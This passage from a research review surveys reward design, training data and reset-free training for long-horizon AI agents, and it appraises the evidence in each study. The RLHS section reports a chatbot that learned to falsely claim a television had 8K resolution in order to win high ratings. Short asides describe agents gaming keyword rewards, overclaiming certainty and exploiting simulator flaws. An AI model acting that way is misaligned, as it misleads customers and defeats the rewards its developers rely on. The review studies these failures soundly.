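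How much this helps depends on what the algorithm compares the returns with. One of the methods tested in *GEM* normalises returns across a whole batch of attempts. The average return over all turns in this example is about 0.21, so in a failed attempt, opening the order list still gets a small positive update and turns 3 to 10 get a negative one. But the update slightly discourages opening the basket on turn 6 of a successful attempt, because the next reward is four turns away and the return is only 0.16. PPO avoids this by comparing each return with an estimate of the return expected from the current page.

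Discounting also weakens the incentive to prepare, since the reward for placing the order has only 48% of its value on turn 3.

The four families therefore treat the failed attempt quite differently:

| Design | Turns 1 and 2 | Turn 3, the mistake | Turns 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with GRPO | Penalty | Same penalty | Same penalty |
| Milestone reward in MiRA | Small reward | No reward | No reward, if the critic recognises the wrong order |
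| Hindsight in HCAPO | Penalty | No extra blame | No extra blame |
| Hindsight in HPO | Smaller penalty | Larger penalty, if the embeddings differ enough | Smaller penalty for steps that resemble successful ones |
| Discounted rewards per turn, normalised by batch | Slight reward | Penalty | Same penalty |

*GEM* reports that GRPO did poorly in the number game and Sudoku because it gives every turn the same advantage and so loses the information in the rewards for individual turns. PPO earned the highest return in Sudoku, which is evidence that it learned more efficiently. It may not have planned better, though, because the agent can earn part of the return by filling in easy cells.

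All of these rewards are based on what the agent has already done, whereas an overseer's approval can be based on a prediction of an action's consequences.

### Partial credit and model size

A developer can also make the final score more detailed. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four such rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary has to obey common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and the user's own constraints, such as a budget. The rewards were:

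- "success", which gives 1 point only if the plan meets every requirement;
- "macro", which adds a point for meeting all the common-sense rules and another for meeting all the user's constraints;
- "sum", which also adds the fraction of each kind of requirement that the plan meets;
- "curriculum", which starts with "sum" and moves to "success" during training.

A plan that meets seven of eight common-sense rules and three of four constraints would earn 1.625 points under "sum" and nothing under "macro" or "success". All four rewards score only the finished plan, and GRPO applies that score equally to every turn in the attempt. In the kettle task, a reward like "sum" would give partial credit for the correct address, but it would reduce the penalties for turns 3 and 8 equally.

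The table shows success rates on 1,000 test tasks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Success | Macro | Sum | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from a staged reward, that the largest does best with the most detailed one, and that a reward for success alone is never the best choice. The results only weakly support these conclusions. The "success" reward is within 3.3 points of the best at every size and comes second at two of them. The researchers report no margins of error, and with 1,000 tasks, chance can produce a difference of two or three points. The clearest difference is the 5.8 points between "sum" and "curriculum" for the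 largest model, but even that could be due to variation between training runs.

The outcome reward probably did well because the models had first learned from 1,198 successful examples. After that, even the smallest model succeeded 6.9% of the time, so about 44% of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success when training with the reward began. Before it learned from the examples, its success rate was zero, so it would have learned nothing from this reward.

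Wu and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned something more general, using seven sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning with "sum" lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.9% to 36.7%, while "macro" raised it to 42.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to overly detailed rewards, which may have made the model specialise in travel plans. But the score also fell to 38.7% with "success", the least detailed reward, so detail cannot be the whole explanation. Every reward improved the scores of the two smaller models. Because the questions require searches with several steps, the drop with "sum" suggests that it did not teach the largest model a general ability to plan, though the questions also depend on other skills.

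### Do outcome rewards become uninformative?

Chen and colleagues claim in their survey that outcome-only signals "grow uninformative as horizon grows", and that researchers respond by creating denser signals. Their evidence is a pattern across 1,547 papers, which a single annotator sorted largely by automated rules. The pattern shows what researchers are working on but does not measure how much information an outcome reward contains.

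A pass-or-fail score at the end of a task provides at most one bit of information per attempt. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time gets about 0.97 bits from each attempt, whether the task takes 10 turns or 100, but the longer task spreads this over ten times as many decisions. Length hurts learning most when it also makes success rare. At a success rate of 0.5%, each attempt provides only about 0.05 bits.

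An outcome reward can still be enough for an agent that succeeds reasonably often. The TravelPlanner agents learned well from a single reward at the end of each attempt, after about nine tool calls. The agent that topped the AppWorld leaderboard also learned well without intermediate rewards. An outcome reward provides less information about each decision than intermediate rewards do, but it still provides some.

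Denser signals can also mislead researchers. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. In the MiRA study, Gemini models wrote the subgoals, checked whether the agent had reached them and classified its failures. The success rates are less vulnerable to this problem because they depend on the benchmark's own checks. People also agreed with 37 of 40 failure labels.

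The test proposed earlier, which scores only an early choice that the agent cannot reverse, could help distinguish better planning from faster learning. Researchers could give it to two agents that succeed equally often on familiar shops, one trained with step rewards and the other on outcomes alone. They could check separately whether step rewards sped up learning by counting the attempts each agent needed in training.

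## Which training tasks and data build extended planning?

An agent can learn to plan only if some of its training tasks require planning, however well the developer designs the reward. Researchers have a hard time learning which tasks and data help from ordinary language models, because the models' pre-training data are too large and too poorly documented. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training small models from scratch in an artificial world where they controlled all the data.

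### A crafting game with hidden recipes

In this world, an agent has to make a target item by combining other items. To make a Star Elixir, for example, it needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix is made from Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, and Nymph Gel is made from a Mithril Nugget and Sylph Thread. The agent sees the target and its inventory, which includes a few useless items, but not the recipes, which it has to learn during training. It has up to 20 turns. On each turn, it chooses materials to combine and the environment returns the result.

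The three domains are alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Each has 200 categories of item, with 20 named items per category. The test tasks use the same recipes as the training tasks but new combinations of named items. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle-length tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more. The models have about 100 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind practical agents.

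Men and colleagues first compared two formats for the training data. In one, the model names its materials straight away. In the other, it first writes out what it is trying to make, which recipe produces it and which ingredients are missing, and repeats this for each missing ingredient until it reaches something it can make now. On short tasks, the second format raised the average success rate from 89.5% to 98.9%. The gain was much larger on middle-length tasks (39.3 percentage points) and long ones (45.8 points). The models that answered directly learned faster at first but levelled off lower.

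The paper calls the written reasoning an internal world model because each recipe predicts what an action will produce. But the reasoning also works backwards from the goal, which models needed to do on the star graph and failed to learn, and it gives the model more computation before each action. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on written plans, though it does not isolate the benefit of predicting the environment's response.

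### A small number of longer examples

The second comparison varied the length of the training tasks. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93.12% of new short tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. It could follow the individual recipes but could not chain enough of them together. Adding 5% of the available middle-length data raised the middle-length figure to 51.88%. The average success rate on a single attempt also rose, from 0.39% to 45.13%, so the improvement was not just due to one lucky attempt in eight.

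This extra data did little for long tasks, where the success rate reached only 1.25%. Adding long examples helped more, though less than the paper's text implies. The text describes a rise from 0.00% to 11.46% after adding 5% of the long data, but the model that scored 11.46% had also trained on all the middle-length data. A model trained on all the middle-length data and no long data solved 2.71% of long tasks, so the long examples account for a gain of about 9 points. With half of the long data, the success rate was 78.54%.

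Some of the other results are erratic. Adding the 5% of long data cut average success on middle-length tasks from 87.66% to 41.59%, and raising the share to 50% brought it back to 88.07%. The drop has no obvious explanation, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The jump from almost zero to about half is too big to dismiss as chance, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

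Poor examples greatly reduced the success rate. The researchers mixed four good reasoning patterns with bad ones, in which the model picks materials directly from its inventory and often gets them wrong. With the four good patterns alone, the success rate averaged 79.3% across all three task lengths. Adding four bad patterns lowered it to 26.1%, and adding eight lowered it to 15.2%. With eight, the model almost never completed a medium-length or long task.

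### Distillation compared with GRPO

The researchers then tried to repair these models with further training. One method was GRPO, with a reward only for making the target item. The other was on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own attempts and a teacher model shows how likely it would have been to write each token. Training reduces

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\Big],$$

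where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. If the student picks the wrong material on turn 3, the loss is high at that point even if the rest of the attempt is good.

The table shows average success rates across all three lengths after training on middle-length alchemy tasks. The teacher had a 100% success rate in alchemy.

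| Patterns in pre-training data | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 26.1% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| 4 good, 8 bad | 15.2% | 14.9% | 34.1% |

Neither GRPO nor distillation helped the first model, which already used good patterns. Both helped the second model about equally on a single attempt, but GRPO did better when the model had eight attempts (55.3% against 46.7%), because distillation made its responses less varied. Only distillation helped the third model at first, because the model hardly ever completed a middle-length task and GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. When the model was trained on short tasks instead, GRPO raised its average to 22.6%.

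Distillation's advantage depends heavily on the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher had learned different recipes from the student's for the same items, and also had a 100% success rate with them. Distilling from this teacher lowered the student's success rate on middle-length alchemy tasks from 13.0% to 6.1%, whereas a teacher with matching recipes raised it to 42.2%. The mismatched teacher still improved the student's results in the other two domains. The student seems to have learned the teacher's general way of reasoning while losing some of its own knowledge of alchemy.

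Men and colleagues conclude that post-training is good at selecting planning patterns learned in pre-training, but poor at adding specific knowledge. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They also warn against relying on pass@k to test this view on long tasks, because a model may have learned everything it needs and still fail all eight attempts if it rarely uses a good pattern at every step.

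### Training a model to predict its environment

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested the value of prediction more directly in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They used the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 24 coloured squares and can always be solved in 11 moves or fewer. They trained one group of models only to imitate optimal solutions. A second group first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, then learned to solve the cube. A third group learned both tasks together.

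Probes could read the state of the cube more accurately from the activations of models that had practised prediction. When the researchers replaced the representation of one cube state with that of another, the models that had practised prediction were more likely to choose a good move for the substituted cube, so they relied more on their representation of the state.

The researchers then trained some models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for solving the cube. GRPO worked better than imitation training on the same amount of additional data, especially on cubes that needed many moves, and it produced larger gains in models that had learned to predict the cube's state. Learning prediction before imitation worked better than learning both together, but the models that learned prediction first also saw an extra set of random moves, so part of their advantage may come from more training. The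 models that learned both together used the same cubes as the imitation-only models and still outperformed them, so extra training does not explain their advantage.

Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress on one task and one kind of model. The result does not show that the models planned further ahead, since better state tracking could also explain it.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, tried to train explicit forecasting in a language model with 2 billion parameters. Before each action, their agent writes a short account of what it expects to happen and a percentage chance of success. The training has three stages:

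1. The researchers take a large set of recorded attempts and, at random points, insert a summary of what happened later, with another model's estimate of the chance of success. The agent learns to predict these insertions from the earlier text alone.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, forecasts whose keywords later appear in the attempt, and accurate estimates of success.

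The reward for an estimate $q$ is

$$I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time from a certain point. An estimate of 70% earns 0.49 on average, while an estimate of 100% earns only 0.40, so honesty pays. This is important because the method also uses the estimates as step rewards. Without the penalty for inaccuracy, the agent could collect more reward by always claiming to be certain.

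The first stage was necessary. With only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the agent wrote forecasts that looked plausible but were often wrong. With all three stages, it did better on search and mathematics tasks than agents trained with the other methods the researchers compared. This fits Men and colleagues' finding that post-training brings out abilities more easily than it adds them. However, an agent could satisfy the keyword reward by predicting only obvious events.

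An agent given a separate world model also needs to learn when to consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that prompting rarely teaches this, and recommends reinforcement learning that rewards useful queries.

### Chaining short problems

Long tasks with reliable scoring are scarce, but developers can build them from short ones. *R-HORIZON* (2025) does this by linking mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It removes a number that the second problem needs and defines it using the first problem's answer. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem needs the number 60, the second problem now defines the missing number as the first answer plus 48. The model has to solve the problems in order, and a mistake in the first makes the second answer wrong too.

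The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only the last answer. The table shows its accuracy on single problems and on chains, where every answer had to be correct.

| Training data | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of 2 | MATH-500, chains of 8 | Average on single problems, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 66.4% |
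| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 8.4% | 74.3% |
| Chains of 2 | 65.4% | 34.1% | 21.4% | 76.1% |
| Chains of 4 | 62.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% | 73.7% |

Training on single problems barely improved performance on chains of problems. Training on chains of two improved performance on both chains and single problems, and scores on ordinary AIME problems were 7.5 points higher than after single-problem training. Training on chains of four helped much more with chains of eight, but the average on single problems was slightly lower than after single-problem training.

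After training on single problems, the model solved 95.6% of individual MATH-500 problems. By the compounding formula, it should have completed about 70% of eight-problem chains if its errors were independent, but it completed only 8.4%. After training on chains of four, it completed 50.6% of eight-problem chains, compared with an expected figure of about 64%. The model had become much better at solving several problems in a row, even though it had not improved on individual problems in this set.

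Training on chains of problems is valuable, but it involves little planning, because the question specifies the order of the steps. *R-HORIZON* found that models often stopped early and answered only some of the problems, and that they struggled to divide their reasoning well between problems. Training on chains would correct both faults. A chain could require more planning if it offered several possible next problems, only some of which led to the final answer.

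### Splitting attempts that last for hours

Other tasks are long to begin with. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. An attempt can take 12 hours, and its record is too long for the model's context window.

Researchers collected thousands of attempts at replicating research papers by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and cut each attempt into overlapping pieces. Every piece begins with the task and the part in which the agent reads the paper, followed by a stretch of later work. The agent being trained therefore always sees its goal but has to continue without most of the intervening history. Supervised fine-tuning on these pieces raised its average score on PaperBench, a benchmark for replicating research papers, from 38.63 to 55.92. The average number of turns per attempt rose from about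 115 to 733.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning. They stopped each attempt at a time limit, which they raised in stages, and had another model score the resulting code. This added 6.67 points, for a final score of 62.59, compared with 51.31 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model, and 69.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The paper reports that the improvement carried over to other benchmarks, including bug fixing and machine-learning engineering.

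Most of the gain thus came from imitating a model that was already better at the task. Preparation earns reward only if it helps before the episode's time limit, so raising the limit in stages lets more preparation earn reward.

Even with these limits, training is slow. If it needs 100 updates, one after another, 12-hour attempts would make it take 50 days, even if all the attempts for each update run at the same time. With two-hour attempts, it would take a little over eight days. A fixed limit also makes all the attempts finish together, which overloads the scoring system while the machines that run the agent sit idle. Liu and colleagues used the idle time to start attempts for the next update and carried unfinished ones forward. An attempt that continues across an update contains decisions by two versions of the agent, so it is a less exact guide to the current version.

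### Extending a task under one goal

A task can also require much less work than it appears to. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that is asked to implement a function but only has to change one number, because the environment already contains most of the function. Their system, TerminalHorizon, looks for such shortcuts by having an independent agent attempt each new task. If that agent skips work that the task should require, the system rebuilds the environment and tests it again.

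It then extends the task while keeping the same goal. New requirements have to build on earlier results and go beyond what the original solution can do. An agent that has written a program to analyse sensor readings might next have to handle a faulty sensor, using errors it found in the first stage. An early design decision can make later work easier or harder, unlike in chained mathematics problems, where only a number passes from one problem to the next.

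The system produced 1,535 tasks in 25 professional fields. A stronger model averaged 52.8 turns per attempt on these tasks, compared with 15.6 on the longest of nine other collections the researchers tested it on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the stronger model's attempts and report gains on all 12 benchmarks, including 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and 11.7% on AutomationBench (workplace tasks).

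This suggests that the training transfers beyond the training tasks. But the gains are relative to the original model, so they combine the effect of longer tasks with the effect of imitating a stronger model. Fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the same teacher, but on shorter tasks, would help separate the two.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained on examples of short stretches of work gave up too soon, while those trained on very long examples kept going unnecessarily. The most reliable agent trained on all the short examples and then on a selected half of the long ones, which worked better than using all the long ones.

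Reinforcement learning can add to what an agent learns from such examples. On a benchmark of long command-line tasks, the agent in *T1* (2026) scored 18.9 before training, 23.6 after fine-tuning and 27.9 after reinforcement learning. The paper notes that this comparison tests its whole method, not its step rewards alone.

### Varied tasks and cheap repetition

Some developers expect varied training to give agents general skill at long tasks. The Context's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its model on a large and diverse set of environments, on the theory that agents generalise from many environments much as language models generalise from varied text. Alibaba also recombined tasks with different surrounding software and scoring programs so that the model could not rely on the quirks of one set-up. Xi calls diverse environments a prerequisite for generalisation.

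Men and colleagues' experiments support part of this view. Distillation on alchemy tasks alone raised the second model's success rate on middle-length farming tasks from 9.7% to 30.9%, so a way of planning can spread from one domain to another. But this happened only with patterns the model had already seen in both domains. When one pattern was missing from the farming data, training the model to use it more in alchemy had no effect on farming.

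Training on varied tasks can also make a model worse at tasks it learned earlier. In another experiment, the model learned from an alchemy teacher, then a farming teacher, then an electronics teacher. When pre-training included a pattern of reasoning that worked in all three domains, the model still solved 91.9% of short alchemy tasks at the end. Without that pattern in pre-training, the figure fell from 90.0% to 15.6% after the electronics teacher. Varied tasks should therefore help most when the same approach to planning works across them.

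The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has objected that tasks must also be easy to repeat. In GRPO, for example, every attempt in a group must start from the same point. A developer can easily reset a mathematics problem or a code repository, but a company cannot restore its customers and competitors to their earlier state to retry a product launch. Even if it could, each attempt might take a year. On this argument, a developer could have thousands of varied long tasks and still be unable to train on most of them by trial and error.

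An agent may need few long attempts if it can learn most of the skill from shorter ones. The large effect of 5% more middle-length data suggests this, as does the size of KLong's gain from imitation. A simulation could also replace the real task, though the agent might learn to exploit the simulation's inaccuracies.

The weakness of this reply is that someone has to supply the long examples. In the crafting game, a program that knew every recipe could write perfect solutions of any length. KLong imitated a stronger model but scored below it. For a year-long project that no available model can complete, a developer would have to rely on records of human work, which often leave out the alternatives people considered and why they rejected them.

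## What changes when the reward covers what happens after the reply or the task?

Longer tasks give an agent more to plan for, but its reward still doesn't cover what happens after the final score. For example, a chatbot's reply might cause a misunderstanding three messages later. Developers can extend the reward to cover such effects. The most direct comparisons between extended rewards and the usual kind come from conversation, where later turns are fairly easy to simulate.

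### Why a single rating discourages questions

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a language model in their place, compare two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Each reply is usually a complete episode, so a clarifying question earns credit only if the rater guesses that it will lead to a better answer.

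In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not want. The other reply asks about such choices first. A language model that rated only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the one with code. Scoring the replies by running their code gave both zero, because the first program was wrong and the second reply had no program. When the score also covered the next two or three turns, the reply that asked first scored much higher, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

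### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM turns this kind of score into a reward. For each reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation with the chatbot. The simulated user has a goal that the chatbot has to discover. The reward for reply $m$ is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,[R^*(c, m, f)],$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R^*$ scores the result. The score adds up success at the task, a penalty for long replies and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Suppose an immediate answer leads to success in 3 of 10 continuations and a question leads to success in 8. If we ignore the other two parts, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.8.

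Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers simulated only the next one to three turns. On a document-writing task, all three versions did better than training on immediate rewards, including an immediate reward with the same three parts as the longer-horizon one. This is the study's best evidence that the longer horizon itself helped, though it covers only one task.

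The table compares the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same model when prompted to ask questions and with one version of CollabLLM.

| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is relative to the prompted model, and the absolute differences are about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but this is less surprising because training directly rewarded engagement.

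On a set of questions about passages of text, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16.3% for the original model. It also asked unnecessarily in about 28% of clear cases, up from about 10%. The gap between ambiguous and clear cases grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had also become better at distinguishing them.

In a further test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, although one participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. None of the assistants used a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from training on longer-term rewards.

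### Comparing whole dialogues

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) replace ratings of replies with comparisons of complete conversations. They argue that a rater must see how the user responds to a question, and what the chatbot does with the response, to know whether asking it was better than answering directly.

In their method, MTPO, the value of reply $y$ after conversation $x$ is

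$$Q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,[P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi') \mid x, y],$$

where $P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation to one produced by a comparison policy, $\pi'$. (The full version also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.) If a question leads to conversations that win 70% of these comparisons and a lecture leads to ones that win 40%, training favours the question. The model serves as its own opponent and improves against itself. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this process settles on a policy that no other policy beats on average.

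They tested MTPO on simulated lessons, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing at first how the student prefers to learn. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, judged pairs of lessons. The table shows how often it preferred the first method's lesson. The MTPO results are for a variant that did slightly better than the basic one.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
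|---|---|---|
| Whole-dialogue RLHF against single-reply RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-reply RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against whole-dialogue RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The comparison in the first row comes closest to changing only how much of the conversation the reward covers. The benefit was small for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. MTPO's further gains come from learning directly from preferences instead of converting them into a fixed reward.

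Like CollabLLM, another baseline continued the conversation after each of two replies before judging them. It did no better than rating the replies directly. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates based on such continuations go out of date as the model changes during training. Some versions of CollabLLM reduce this problem by running new simulations with the current model.

The students and judges in these lessons were language models. A judge's preference also does not show whether the teacher asked more questions or prepared its explanations better.

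### Asking for the rating after the purchase

A rating at the end of a conversation can still come too early. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and a shop's chatbot falsely claims that one has it. The customer buys it and gives the chatbot a high rating, then discovers at home that it doesn't have 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on immediate ratings taught a chatbot to make such claims. Satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the customers' purchases fell.

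In their alternative, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer then rates the conversation in light of that outcome. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim can still affect what the customer buys, but not how sharp the television's picture is.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

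| Measure | Immediate ratings in training | Ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

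This is strong evidence that the second chatbot misled people less in this setting. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed the difference. But the setting was narrow, since participants chose from a few fixed questions and learned for certain whether a product was suitable. The effects of bad medical or financial advice might take years to appear, and a rater might never connect them to the advice.

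The later rating rewarded the chatbot for reporting the product's features truthfully, so it could improve without planning further ahead.

### Tidying a shared workspace

The reward can also cover a series of separate tasks. Suppose an agent works in a shared folder. Tidying the folder takes time and lowers the agent's score on the current task by 1 point, but raises its score on each of the next ten tasks by 0.3 points. Tidying therefore reduces the total reward by 1 point if the reward covers only the current task, but increases it by $10 \times 0.3 - 1 = 2$ points if the reward covers all eleven.

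Two things have to change for training to encourage tidying. The folder has to stay tidy when the next task begins, and later rewards have to count when training adjusts how likely the agent is to tidy.

| | Reward for one task | Reward for all eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Folder reset after each task | −1 | −1 |
| Folder kept between tasks | −1 | +2 |

Training without resets therefore does not necessarily reward an agent for long-term results. An agent could work in the same folder for months and still have no incentive to tidy it for later tasks if each task's score is credited only to the actions taken during that task.

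Tidying stops being worthwhile near the end of the series, just as preparation does near the end of an episode, because the agent needs at least four later tasks to make up for the reward it loses by tidying.

### Agents that are not reset between tasks

Romain Froger and colleagues studied such a series in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). Their agents keep their conversation history, memory and files from one task to the next, along with the effects of earlier actions. The researchers built the series from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro. GAIA2 contains tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email and calendars, according to the model report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), and SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding problems.

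According to Voss, agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and earlier mistakes accumulated. Froger and colleagues then used sequential reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a series of tasks so that it experiences how its earlier actions affect later tasks. The trained agents were more reliable in continuous use, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without further training (zero-shot transfer).

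Voss's article gives no figures for the decline, the improvement or the transfer, so it is weak evidence about their size. It also does not specify whether an action early in the series gets credit for rewards on later tasks. If early actions get no such credit, the agent may have learned to cope with clutter without learning to prevent it. Researchers could test whether an agent has learned prevention by telling it in some trials that more tasks will follow and in others that none will. An agent that tidies for the sake of later tasks should tidy less when told there are none.

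*CRONOS* (2026) had simulated robots perform four tasks in a row without stopping. Robots trained episodically, with frequent resets, did about as well on the first task as those trained with fewer resets, but worse on later tasks. On the second task, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets, compared with 26% after episodic training, and another succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 18%. On the fourth task, training with fewer resets nearly doubled the first model's success rate and tripled the second's. The trend was similar for series of tasks that the robots had not practised. The robots trained with fewer resets may have learned to leave objects in convenient places, or may just have become used to finding them where they would not normally be.

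Keeping the results of earlier work does not always help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five research agents both when they kept their state between tasks and when they started afresh. On average, each agent made faster progress when it kept its state, mostly because it reached a first valid solution sooner. The final results were not consistently better.

In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, researchers reset the agent's working environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where agents had been doing badly and hurt where they had been doing well. One possible explanation is that a reset removes both mistakes and useful work. But chance could explain part of the pattern, because an agent that happened to do badly on a task would tend to do better on a second run even without a reset.

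The training method closest to the workspace example is "Connect the Dots" (Chen et al., 2026), which alternates between episodes where the agent solves a task and episodes where it updates its notes about the environment. Training covers the whole sequence, so the agent can get credit for good notes through better results on later tasks.

### What a reset prevents

Resets are useful in training because they undo damage. A robot that knocks a cup off a table cannot practise picking it up until someone puts it back. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) describes one solution, a second policy trained to return the robot to its starting position after each attempt.

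Learning without resets works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested reset-free learning in environments with different amounts of irreversible damage. Performance collapsed as recovery became possible less often, because agents got permanently stuck. The *CRONOS* project page reports that simply continuing to train existing robot models without resets failed, but that choosing carefully when to use a limited number of resets helped, as did correcting biases in the original models.

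Some developers compromise by only partly resetting the environment between episodes. The phone agent in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) returns to the home screen after each episode, but changed files and copied text may remain. A full reset takes several minutes and could not delete a post the agent had already published online. The developers still do a full reset from time to time, because leftovers from earlier episodes could make the training tasks trivial. For instance, a file the agent is supposed to create might already exist.

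### Average reward for work that never ends

An agent that maintains a shared folder indefinitely has no final task at which to add up its score. An alternative to discounting its rewards is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\Big].$$

Suppose the agent earns 5 points per task without tidying. If it tidies on every tenth task, then over each ten tasks it loses 1 point by tidying but avoids losing 3, so its average rises to 5.2.

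With a discount factor, whether tidying is worthwhile depends on the delay before the savings arrive. If γ is 0.9 per task, tidying once is worth about 0.76 points instead of 2, and if γ is below about 0.785, it is not worth doing. If the savings began twenty tasks later, they would be worth only about 0.21 points with γ at 0.9, less than the points lost by tidying. The long-run average would still be 5.2, because it weights rewards equally however late they arrive.

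The average has a peculiarity of its own. Tidying once gains 2 points but leaves the long-run average unchanged, since 2 points spread over an unlimited number of tasks come to nothing. Algorithms therefore compare individual actions using the differential return, which adds up how far each reward is above or below the average:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \big(R_{t+k} - \bar r\big).$$

For an agent that never tidies, the average reward is 5. Tidying once gives one reward of 4 and ten of 5.3, so the differential return is +2 and training favours tidying. As the agent tidies more often, its average reward rises.

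Developers can also keep the discount factor but remove the artificial endings. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* adapts a common robot-learning algorithm to run without ending episodes. With small changes to the reward, the adapted algorithm did as well as the episodic version or better, and its performance depended less on the choice of discount factor.

### When a time limit is not an ending

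Many episodes end only because the developer set a time limit. A simulated robot learning to hop might train for 200 steps at a time, although nothing in the task ends at step 200. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that training should distinguish between these cutoffs and endings that are part of the task.

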